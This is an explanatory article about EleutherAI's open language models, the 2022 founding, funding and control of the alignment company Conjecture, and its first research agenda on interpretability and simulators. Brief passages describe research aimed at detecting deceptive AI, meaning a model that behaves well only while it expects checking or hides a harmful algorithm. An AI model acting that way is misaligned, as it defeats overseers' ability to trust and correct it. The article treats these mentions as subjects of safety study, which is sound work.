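# Conjecture's founding by EleutherAI members and its first research agenda

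## What was EleutherAI, and what was interpretability research in early 2022?

Conjecture is a London company that researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers or users intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it on 8 April 2022. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had spent nearly two years building large language models and giving them away. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Several of Conjecture's early projects were in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts.

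### How EleutherAI began, and what it built

In mid-2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and let only selected researchers use it. A few hobbyists on Discord, a chat platform, began to joke about building a copy. Leahy still had free access to Google's TPU processors from earlier work on GPT-2, and the joke turned into a project. EleutherAI wrote in a retrospective on its first year that nobody had expected to get very far. The group opened its own Discord server in July 2020 under the name LibreAI and soon renamed itself EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI now lists Leahy, Black and Leo Gao as its founders.

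OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so the volunteers collected their own and put it online as the Pile on New Year's Day 2021. *The Pile* (2021), by Gao, Stella Biderman, Black and colleagues, describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Web pages from a general crawl make up 18% of it. The rest includes medical and physics papers, court opinions, novels, film subtitles, chat logs and program code.

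Black released EleutherAI's first models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, on 21 March 2021. The numbers refer to billions of parameters. The developers had left the files on their hard drives for months because they saw the models as mere "proofs of concept", and the interest surprised them. In June 2021 Ben Wang released GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters, and reported that it performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

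The largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, took another half a year. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, had promised the graphics processors in January 2021. Neither side paid the other. In return for the hardware, the collective would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights (the trained parameters). A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the hardware. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the volunteers let the training continue because the model kept improving, and stopped it in late January 2022 after 400 billion tokens. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model, which has 20 billion parameters, at the start of February and released it for anyone to download under a permissive licence on 9 February.

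*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that was, as far as its creators knew, the largest of its type with public weights. By their count it was the thirteenth-largest dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, and the largest had more than 500 billion parameters. On the seven language tasks in the announcement, it averaged 49.3%, against 54.0% for the largest GPT-3 model and 50.4% for FairSeq, a public model with 13 billion parameters. In the paper's longer comparison, it beat FairSeq on 22 of 32 evaluations and lost on four, with the other six too close to call. In early 2022, researchers outside the large AI labs who wanted to study the internals of a large language model had little else to work with.

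### How the volunteers worked

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest account of how the collective worked, written by its own members. EleutherAI had no offices and no formal membership. It consisted of a Discord server that anyone could join, and newcomers could immediately read everything except a few administrators' channels. Members did nearly all their work in text and seldom held calls, so the server was also a searchable record of how each project had gone, including failed experiments.

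A project began when a member became curious about something, often a new paper. That member usually ran the first experiments alone and, if the results looked promising, recruited volunteers on the server, asked for a share of the donated computing power and perhaps got a channel for the project. Other members read along and offered help. Phang and colleagues compare this with open-source software, where many strangers inspect the same code and catch each other's mistakes. They also note that working this openly was unusual. BigScience, another large open collaboration, used an invitation-only Slack, and LAION, which also had a public Discord server, kept a second, private one for research that was not ready to show.

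Credentials mattered little at EleutherAI. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and Phang and colleagues say that some people with no research experience were leading projects within weeks. The author list of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper partly supports this. Eric Hallahan, one of its three lead authors, had signed the first-year retrospective as an undergraduate, and Laurence Golding, who worked on the evaluations, had signed as a web developer.

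The same paper gives a good example of the collective's candour, disclosing a coding mistake that the team noticed only when training had gone too far to restart. Each layer of the model normalises its input twice, separately, where the design had one shared step. Black and colleagues printed the intended formula next to the actual one and added that small-scale tests showed no loss in performance.

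Much of what members learned never appeared in a formal paper. They posted it on the group's blog or, if it concerned alignment, on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in that field. Alignment had its own section of the server and a reading group for beginners. Members also worked on interpretability, but in October 2022 Phang and colleagues still described that work as unpublished. The people who left for Conjecture therefore had considerable experience training large models but no published body of interpretability research from EleutherAI.

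Because EleutherAI worked in the open, outsiders could take an idea from its server and publish it first without giving credit, which Phang and colleagues call an acceptable sacrifice. Relying on unpaid work was a harder problem. Most contributors fitted their research around a job, and people who had joined a project with enthusiasm drifted away or delivered late. The 2022 announcement included a reminder for anyone who found bugs that "we do this in our free time". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, EleutherAI eventually concluded that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week was unsustainable for most contributors. According to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, it became an institute in 2023, with donations, grants and a board of directors that included Leahy.

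### The case for giving models away

Many people who worried about AI thought EleutherAI was doing harm. Its members responded in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a blog post published before the group's first anniversary.

Their main argument was that safety researchers need access to the model itself. A researcher who uses a model through a company's interface sees only the text that goes in and comes out, and cannot study the computation in between. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in larger ones. The members took seriously the possibility that the first AI system to transform the world would be a scaled-up version of the same design. GPT-3 had existed for a while without causing a catastrophe, so they thought models of its size were safe to practise on before the dangerous ones arrived.

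They also thought it was too late for secrecy. They estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a simple recipe and enough money were sufficient to build such a model. Several well-funded groups had already trained comparable models, and if unpaid volunteers could attempt one, so could any government or large company, the actors that the members expected to do nearly all the harm. On fake text, they compared language models with Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with doctored pictures and nobody had banned the study of image editing. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy similarly said that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that the group's best contribution was to give academics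 access.

The members said they would not release a model of unprecedented size, giving a quadrillion parameters as an example, because no one could know what it was capable of. Leahy repeated the point in April 2022, saying that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art.

The 99% figure has no calculation behind it, and the argument from well-funded actors is weak evidence of what everyone else might do with free weights. The benefits are easier to document, and Black and colleagues could list papers that earlier public models had made possible, including work on how much training text a model memorises and how it stores facts. The whole case also depends on timing. The risk added by publishing a model is small while others are well ahead but grows considerably once they lose that lead. Black and colleagues accept that their argument "hinges crucially on the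 particular circumstances of this release".

EleutherAI also could not review ideas before people discussed them on its open server, though it could review a finished model before releasing it. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that EleutherAI relied on community norms to deal with it. Conjecture would instead keep its work internal unless it decided otherwise after a review.

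Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell wrote the alignment discussion in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. They thought language models did not fit older alignment theory well, because the theory assumed a coherent agent with goals, while what a language model seems to pursue changes with the prompt. They listed mechanistic interpretability first among promising approaches, hoping it might reveal a deceptive or otherwise harmful algorithm inside a model before the model did damage.

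### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in an artificial network does a small sum. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. One common choice for the function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero:

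ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

For example, if a neuron has weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, inputs of 3 and 1 give 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the neuron is on, with an activation of 2.5. Inputs of 2 and 3 give −0.5, so the ReLU switches the neuron off. GPT-style models mostly use a smoothed version of the ReLU that works on the same idea.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. Chris Olah, who led the best-known work in this area, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gives examples from image networks in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*: one neuron detects cars, another curves, and another floppy ears. Olah calls a group of features and the weights connecting them a circuit. For example, a car detector may draw on a window detector for the upper part of the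 image and a wheel detector for the lower part.

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned this picture into a research programme. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary, found substantive evidence in the essay for features and circuits, which leaves the claim about different networks as the weakest of the three. The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* supports that claim by reporting curve-detecting neurons in every vision model its authors had explored in detail, but it also acknowledges that researchers disagreed about whether features were meaningful at all.

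By mid-2020, Olah's team believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. Some of the others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated features. One neuron, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An observer cannot tell from its activation alone which of the two is in the picture, so any circuit that runs through it is hard to interpret.

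One solution is to study directions, meaning linear combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. A feature may correspond to such a direction. Suppose a feature lies along the direction (0.8, −0.6) in a layer with two neurons. Its strength is 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second. Activations of (5, 0) give 4, so the feature is strongly present. Activations of (3, 4) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent, although both neurons are active.

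Directions also suggest why polysemantic neurons exist. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more features than that if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. Put three features A, B and C in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

When A alone is present, the layer holds the vector (1, 0). The reading along A is 1, and the readings along B and C are −1/2 each, which a ReLU turns into zero, so nothing is lost. But when A and B occur together, the vector is (1/2, √3/2), and the readings along A and B are each 1/2 instead of 1. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time.

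In early 2022, superposition was a plausible explanation with some suggestive examples, such as neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to both cars and dogs. Researchers at Anthropic did not publish a systematic demonstration in small artificial networks until September.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-3 and all of EleutherAI's language models are transformers, which have parts that InceptionV1 lacks. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which has 6,144 numbers in GPT-NeoX-20B. Each layer reads this vector and adds another vector to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. If the stream for a token is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 2), the next layer reads (1, 2).

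Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. For the token at position i it gives every position j up to and including i a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, after multiplying each by a matrix that fixes what the head passes on:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

In the sentence "Anna lost her keys", a head might put most of its weight for "her" on "Anna" and so copy information about Anna to the position of "her". An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which Black and colleagues call a feed-forward layer, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies the ReLU or a similar function to each number in the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. Each number passed through this function corresponds to one neuron of the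 language model. One neuron might activate on French text, and the second matrix would then raise the probability of French words.

In most transformers the attention heads of a layer write to the stream before the MLP layer reads it. GPT-NeoX-20B runs the two side by side to save time, so that each of its 44 layers computes

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

where x is the residual stream, Attn stands for the 64 attention heads and FF for the MLP layer. LN₁ and LN₂ are the two normalisation steps that were meant to be one.

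### The logit lens

Finally, the model turns the last vector in the stream into a prediction using a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked what would happen if one applied this last step early, to the vectors halfway through the network. This technique, which the post calls the logit lens, needs no training and only a few lines of code.

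Nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, a stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The middle layers produced sensible words. After "GPT-3, an", some layers favoured "enormous" or "massive". After "model with 175", the top candidate was "million" in some layers and a comma in later ones; the correct answer was "billion". The predictions moved towards the final one from layer to layer, and often came close to it well before the last layer.

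The lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, and the lens would then show gibberish. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the vector in its old coordinates is easier than rotating it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over one big one.

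The post also reported that the input seemed to disappear immediately, since after one layer the vector already looked more like the final prediction than like the input token. Readers objected that the post measured this difference with KL divergence, which is not a true distance. Nostalgebraist added new plots, which showed a much smaller jump. The input token often stayed among the top few hundred or few thousand candidates, and a rare word such as "plasma", which the model would have to copy later, stayed unusually high.

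Nostalgebraist warned that the vectors probably hold information that does not show up as a prediction of the next token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later reported a more serious problem, that the logit lens was unreliable and failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo. The explanation was drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently, so a matrix that fits the last layer can decode an earlier one incorrectly. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned translation for each layer. Researchers have kept using the logit lens, and posts on the Alignment Forum still cited it in July 2026.

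### What Anthropic had added by the spring of 2022

The logit lens shows what a layer's vector would predict, but not how the layer produced it. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that Olah and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, studied the mechanism. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Black and colleagues cite as evidence that reverse engineering language models was already producing results. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Once the attention weights are fixed, such a model is linear, so its output is a sum of contributions from separate paths that researchers can examine one by one.

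They found that a model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which. A one-layer model can also use a single earlier token, so "keep" earlier in the text makes "mind" more likely after "in". In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can build on heads in the first, and a new mechanism appears, called the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This lets a model that has read "Mrs Dursley" once complete a later "Mrs" with "Dursley".

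In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, argued that induction heads account for much of a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text. They had direct evidence for small models without MLP layers, where removing the heads reduced this ability. For larger models, their evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time, early in training.

Anthropic's method did not extend to MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The method's sum of paths depends on linearity, which the ReLU or a smoothed version of it breaks. Many of the neurons are also polysemantic, so studying them one at a time reveals little.

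## Who founded Conjecture, when, and with whose money?

Leahy was already preparing a new company by December 2021, when Anthropic published its first paper on transformer circuits. Conjecture announced its launch on 8 April 2022, naming three founders and seven investors (Conjecture, 2022). The next day Adam Shimi, one of its first employees, opened a two-day question session on the Alignment Forum, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Several researchers asked sceptical questions, and Leahy's replies are the fullest account of why he set the company up as he did.

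### When the company began

Published dates for the founding run from late 2021 to April 2022, because people have dated different events.

Leahy wrote in the question session that Conjecture had been "in the making" for close to a year and had not been a secret. He had discussed it with alignment researchers, grant-makers and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its money and time. That would put the start of planning around the spring or summer of 2021, well before EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B.

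Some later critics of Conjecture say it was founded in late 2021 with a team of four. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) recalled a "chaotic group of 7" first gathering in a cramped London coworking space two years earlier, which points to February 2022. The company was legally formed on 9 March 2022, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a profile based on company filings.

Conjecture's company history page, *Our Story*, and its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) also give March as the date. The retrospective counts three founders and five early employees. March is the best date for the founding, although a few people were evidently working together earlier. The announcement came on 8 April.

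### Who came from EleutherAI?

Two of the three founders, Leahy and Black, came from EleutherAI. The third, Gabriel Alfour, has no documented connection with it. He had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm with more than 30 staff that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos, so he knew more about running a growing company than Leahy or Black did.

The entry for Conjecture on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the founders and early staff as mostly former members of EleutherAI. In its announcement, the company described the team as "mostly EleutherAI alumni and previously independent researchers like Adam Shimi", which means the two groups together made up most of the team. The company gave no numbers for either group.

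| Person | Role at Conjecture | Connection with EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder and chief executive | Co-founder |
| Sid Black | Co-founder; interpretability research | Co-founder; technical lead for its large models |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founder | None documented; came from Marigold |
| Adam Shimi | Ran the incubator for new researchers | None documented; came from independent research |
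| Kyle McDonell | Early researcher, role poorly documented | Co-wrote the alignment discussion in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper |
| janus | Pseudonym of two researchers who wrote about simulators | Unconfirmed |
| Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge, Dan Braun, Eric Winsor | Interpretability research | Unconfirmed |

The unconfirmed entries are people whose work for Conjecture is on record but whose earlier careers are not. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of posts about the company, lists a post by Winsor on a normalisation step in transformers, one by Millidge (under the name beren) and Black on weight matrices, and one that janus co-wrote. These bylines don't show where the writers worked before. The surviving record confirms that only a few of the early staff came from EleutherAI, though the usual claim that most of them did may well be true.

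In reply to readers of the announcement, Leahy wrote that he and Black still moderated EleutherAI's server, organised things and helped decide which projects to pursue, though they had less time for it. He added that he had held a day job for most of EleutherAI's existence, and that the only change was that his new job was more demanding. Conjecture's staff would also occasionally contribute to EleutherAI projects.

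The founders moved their working hours to Conjecture and kept a part-time role in EleutherAI. Leahy said he was still open to releasing larger models through the collective, but this was no longer a priority, and Black, the technical lead for that work, had much less time. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI and hired from the same Discord server, said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had basically split in two, with capabilities work going to his company and alignment work to Conjecture. His account leaves out the volunteers who stayed and the institute that EleutherAI became that year, with Leahy on its board.

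### The investors and the sums

The investors named in the announcement were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Daniel Gross, who had co-founded a start-up accelerator; Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The list was incomplete ("among others"), and the company did not reveal how much any of them had invested.

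Leahy came closest to giving a total in the question session, where he mentioned "the ~8 digit investment we were looking for". That is at least ten million in whatever currency he had in mind, but it describes what the founders wanted, not what they received. Critics of the company later wrote that it had raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. They had sent Conjecture a draft, and the company's angry reply did not dispute the figure. This is weak support, since the reply also declined to address the draft point by point, but the figure fits Leahy's eight digits.

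Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a larger figure for total funding, $25 million as of December 2022, and credits Conjecture's own website. That figure does not appear in the announcement, the retrospective or the company's history page. In the retrospective, published in late November 2022, Conjecture wrote that limited funding was forcing it to concentrate on a single research agenda.

Conjecture's accounts raise the possibility that investors had put in about $25 million by the end of 2023, a year later than Longterm Wiki has it. The yearly changes that Endole reports imply that the company then had liabilities of about £21.1 million, against assets of about £8.9 million. A year later its liabilities were down to £0.4 million, but its assets had fallen by only £4.6 million, so it could not have repaid that much from its own assets. Creditors may have exchanged what they were owed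 for shares, which is common when a start-up takes early investment as convertible loans. But Endole's summary does not identify the creditors, so this is a guess. For 2022, roughly $10 million is the better-supported figure, and $25 million has no first-hand source.

### Why a company and not a charity?

Most organisations that worked only on alignment in 2022 depended on donations. Conjecture argued that a company with products could raise money faster and give its researchers more freedom. It also argued that if many investors were interested, the founders could choose those who supported the mission and then promise researchers several years of security.

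Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, was unconvinced. He pointed out in adamShimi's session that effective altruist donors, including FTX, seemed to have plenty of money and didn't ask for a product in return. He added that building and maintaining products would take a lot of resources.

Leahy wrote that grant-makers were good at small and medium grants but generally not interested in giving an eight-digit sum to an unproven team with unusual ideas. He also found their conditions more burdensome than those of the Silicon Valley investors he had met, which surprised some of his colleagues. The FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, did not yet exist when the founders started raising money.

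Speed mattered to him because he thought AI systems with general human-level abilities might be only a few years away. Within five years, he wanted Conjecture to be able to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a different approach to alignment. Given the funding available in 2022, he judged that venture capital was the quickest way to reach that scale while keeping the founders in charge. He wrote that the strategy would change if Open Philanthropy (a large grant-maker) and FTX offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

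Leahy planned to have largely separate teams build business software on top of the company's language models, so that the engineers who trained the models could keep working on alignment. He did not yet know what the products would be. He planned to spend the first months on infrastructure and models, then build a series of prototypes. He told one questioner that the investors wanted to see progress more than profit, and that settling on one main product so early would be a mistake. He also said that Shimi's incubator had nothing to do with the commercial side.

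When Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that also worked on alignment with current machine-learning methods, Leahy gave three reasons for training large models in-house: researchers could compare models of different sizes, they could study properties that might appear only near the state of the art, and the company could make better products. The product teams might be separate from the researchers, but both would depend on the same models, so commercial needs could influence which models the company trained.

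The plan also took longer than the founders had hoped. Despite Leahy's doubts about grants, Conjecture spent much of 2022 seeking money from the established alignment funders. In its November retrospective, Conjecture said this had taken far more of its senior people's time than expected, and that researchers had spent months making their work easier for funders to assess. The company had only recently begun to build a product team, which was becoming a separate brand called Lemma Labs. It now thought it should have started on products earlier and focused more on venture capital. The experience supports Leahy's view that grants would not pay for his plans, but it also shows that the investors' money had not given the researchers as much independence as the announcement promised.

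### Who controlled the company?

The founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and all the power on the board. They told investors from the beginning that they would never give up control, and they intended to keep it even if the company went public. Leahy told readers of the announcement that he held the board's only seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. Critics later understood that venture capitalists owned around a third of the company.

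This arrangement protected the research from investors who might want quick returns, but it offered no protection from the founders. A participant called Chinese Room asked what would guarantee that Conjecture used safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit if it was the first to build it. AGI is a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Leahy replied that nothing could. He wrote that he would irreversibly bind himself to humanity's interests if he knew how, but that most such attempts were "security theater". He could only point to his past conduct and pledge to remain in control of Conjecture. He also thought that the situation in question would be extremely fortunate, since almost anyone with an aligned AGI would be preferable to anyone with a misaligned one.

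Another participant, Ofer, asked whether this was a formal pledge, whether the other founders would make it too if their votes were needed for a majority, and whether Leahy could hand his control to someone else. Leahy did not answer. The questions were reasonable, because a promise to stay in charge is useful only while the person who made it remains trustworthy and available. A company can limit its leaders' power in its constitution, for instance by giving outside directors power in certain circumstances, and Leahy did not explain why Conjecture had not done this.

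Control later became more concentrated. According to Endole, Black resigned as a director on 20 December 2023. Endole's profile of the company in early 2026 listed Leahy as the only remaining director and the only person with significant control. *Connor Leahy*, a profile on the interview site CEOInterviews, has since described him as Conjecture's former chief executive and as US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. The site is not a strong source for a change of management, and the profile does not establish who controls the company now.

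### Would another AI company speed up the race?

Conjecture called itself an "artificial general intelligence company" on its website and promised to avoid dangerous races between AI developers. The most popular question of the session, also from Ofer, was how a new AGI company would avoid making the race worse and how it could prove to other developers that it was not competing.

Leahy conceded the first part, writing that the website was "overzealous" and that the company would change the wording. He said Conjecture took AGI seriously but did not aim to bring it closer. He had no concrete way to prove this beyond saying so publicly and behaving consistently, and he invited suggestions. Readers gave Ofer's question 43 points and Leahy's answer 16.

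Ofer also asked whether people in AI safety approved of the new company. Leahy said that many had reacted well, especially to the interpretability plans, but that others had worried about the for-profit structure, the research directions and the founders' history with EleutherAI. He treated approval as useful evidence but not as a requirement. The founders believed that other researchers undervalued their ideas, so they expected limited enthusiasm. Leahy said he would have taken disapproval more seriously if prominent people had considered the work dangerous, but that none had.

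Perez was concerned about the products, arguing that profitable ones are especially likely to accelerate a race. Leahy disagreed, because existing language models already made so many products possible that a company could earn a great deal without building a stronger model. He said that competing on capabilities was expensive and not in Conjecture's interest. Conjecture would instead try to become good at testing product ideas quickly, and he thought many companies could do the same without getting in each other's way.

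He was probably right that the models of 2022 had many unexplored uses, but this does not fully answer Perez. A successful product attracts money and competitors to the whole field even if the company behind it never trains a record-breaking model. Leahy also expected Conjecture to keep "up with the pace" of progress to build new products. Companies with far larger budgets set that pace, and their models were already much larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. A company that promises to stay just behind the leaders must still train larger models whenever they do, so the promise limited how far ahead Conjecture would go without limiting how much it would spend on capabilities.

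### Why not join an existing laboratory?

Perez asked why the founders had not joined an organisation that already had large models and a safety team. He said that state-of-the-art models took a great deal of time, computing power and engineering, and that alignment researchers could share ideas more easily if they worked at fewer organisations. He thought sharing would be even harder if a new organisation kept its work private by default, as Conjecture intended to.

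Leahy replied that the founders' ideas were too different for them to join an established laboratory and immediately get a team to work on their new way of thinking about GPT. He said they would have had to compromise on the research or spend time gaining influence. He agreed that communication mattered and said Conjecture was already contacting other safety groups, all of which seemed interested. He did not expect model training to take up too much of the engineers' time, given what the founders had learned at EleutherAI.

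Location was another reason. Many of the best-known alignment groups were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Leahy said in an interview later in 2022 that Conjecture could recruit Europeans who couldn't move to the United States. A single post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI risk, had already brought in more good applicants than he could afford to hire.

The founders did build a working laboratory. Conjecture reported that by November 2022 a small engineering team had built its own systems for running large language models and studying their internals. The company considered these systems comparable to those of many large industrial laboratories, but acknowledged that good infrastructure was not in itself progress on alignment. Perez's point about duplicated effort therefore still holds, although the founders could choose their own research questions, which they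 doubted any employer would have allowed.

### What did the collapse of FTX change?

FTX went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud in November 2022, ending the abundant funding that Perez had described in April. The company had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times count that *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cited the following month. Recipients risked having to return much of the money.

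Conjecture was exposed to FTX's collapse because Bankman-Fried was one of its investors and it had also been seeking support from his philanthropic fund, the Future Fund. Conjecture later said it had discussed its plans in August 2022 with the fund's team and about 15 regrantors, people the fund had authorised to recommend or make grants. FTX's bankruptcy closed off the fund as a source of money. The public record does not show how much Bankman-Fried had invested in Conjecture or whether anyone tried to recover it.

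Conjecture published its retrospective on 23 November, less than two weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, but did not mention FTX by name. It wrote that money for alignment was scarce "even before factoring in recent events", and that existing funders could not support its plans for growth. FTX's collapse probably strengthened Conjecture's decision to rely on products and venture capital, but the company had other reasons for it. Conjecture stayed in business, and Endole's figures imply that it had about £7.7 million in the bank at the end of 2023 and 25 employees that year.

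## What did the first research agenda propose?

Conjecture's April 2022 announcement also included less than a page of research plans. The company listed three directions, which it called "still actively evolving". It wanted to find a new way of thinking about large language models, to do interpretability research that would work on very large networks, and to study the history and philosophy of alignment research.

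### The beliefs behind the agenda

Conjecture planned to do mainly prosaic alignment research, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with present machine-learning methods. The founders expected AGI soon and thought the first one would probably use modern architectures and training methods. They generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers make them larger and train them on more data, without any fundamentally new invention. If they were right, the language models of 2022 were precursors of the systems that alignment researchers worried about, and there was little time to study anything else.

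The announcement stated these beliefs without arguing for them. The agenda depends most on the belief about present methods, since knowing how a transformer works is much less useful if AGI works differently. In adamShimi's question session, Leahy said he did not expect that to happen, but that practical experience building alignment methods could be valuable even if it did.

The experimental researchers would train and study models close to the state of the art "without pushing the capabilities frontier". The conceptual researchers would work on familiar alignment problems, including deception (a system that behaves well only while it expects people to check), inner alignment (whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training rewarded), value learning (how a system could infer what people want) and amplification (using AI to help people supervise tasks too hard for them alone).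 They would concentrate on language models and ask how each problem could arise from the incremental adjustments that train a network.

Conjecture considered itself closest in spirit to Redwood Research, because both worked mainly on prosaic alignment and accepted that the field had unusual standards of evidence. It shared Anthropic's interest in interpretability and belief in the scaling hypothesis, but planned to do more conceptual work. Leahy told Perez that Conjecture's agenda had "higher variance" than Redwood's because it included conceptual research and research on how to do research. In other words, he expected more projects to fail but hoped a few would matter a great deal.

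### Interpretability for larger models

Conjecture said its interpretability work would resemble that of Chris Olah and David Bau, an academic who studies how networks store knowledge, but with "less of a focus on circuits-style interpretability". Tracing circuits neuron by neuron had left much of InceptionV1 unexplained, and GPT-NeoX-20B is far larger. It has the usual four MLP neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, or about 1.08 million across its 44 layers, which is too many to examine by hand. Conjecture wanted findings that would still be useful for models with many billions of parameters, though it did not reject circuits.

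One of the agenda's three examples was locating and editing facts in a language model. To find where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher can scramble its internal activations until it no longer answers "Paris", then restore them one place at a time to see which one brings the answer back. Changing the weights at that place may make the model answer "Rome". The researcher can do this without knowing what each neuron represents.

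Another example was to automate the work by training a language model to label neurons or other internal parts, which Conjecture later tried with GPT-3. The last was to study the high-level algorithms behind in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Anthropic had traced part of this ability to induction heads, but Conjecture was more interested in the overall procedure, such as whether a model that reads three translated sentences learns something about translation or just recognises a task it already knows.

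Conjecture argued that researchers need interpretability tools because alignment proposals often assume that someone can inspect or change what a network computes. It also argued that interpretability could make conceptual problems concrete. For example, researchers might turn the question of whether a model could be deceptive into one about whether its internal activations differ when it states something false.

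During the question session, Charlie Steiner asked whether tools developed for the networks of 2022 would also work on more general systems that could handle images and act in the real world. Leahy said they would. He added that explaining why might spread dangerous ideas, so he would first put the explanation through the company's internal review. When another reader later asked about the outcome, Leahy did not reply. The claim that the methods would carry over to more advanced systems was central to the agenda, but outsiders had no way to assess it.

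### Simulators and simulacra

Conjecture also proposed to describe GPT-like models as simulators of text processes instead of as agents with goals. It hoped this would raise new questions about alignment and help predict how language models would develop as they grew. The pseudonymous researcher janus set out the idea in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022.

Earlier theorists had divided hypothetical AI systems into types, which Scott Alexander summarises in *Janus Simulators*. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. Janus argued that GPT is none of these, and began with how developers train it. The network's loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

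loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose a passage continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. One that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because the penalty is large whenever "no" comes up. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, so training rewards the network for being exactly as uncertain as the text warrants.

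To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Janus compared the network to a law of physics, which determines how one state of the world leads to the next but is not an object in that world. In this comparison, the text so far is the state and the network is the law. Janus called the network the simulator and the things it produces in the text, such as a character in a story, simulacra.

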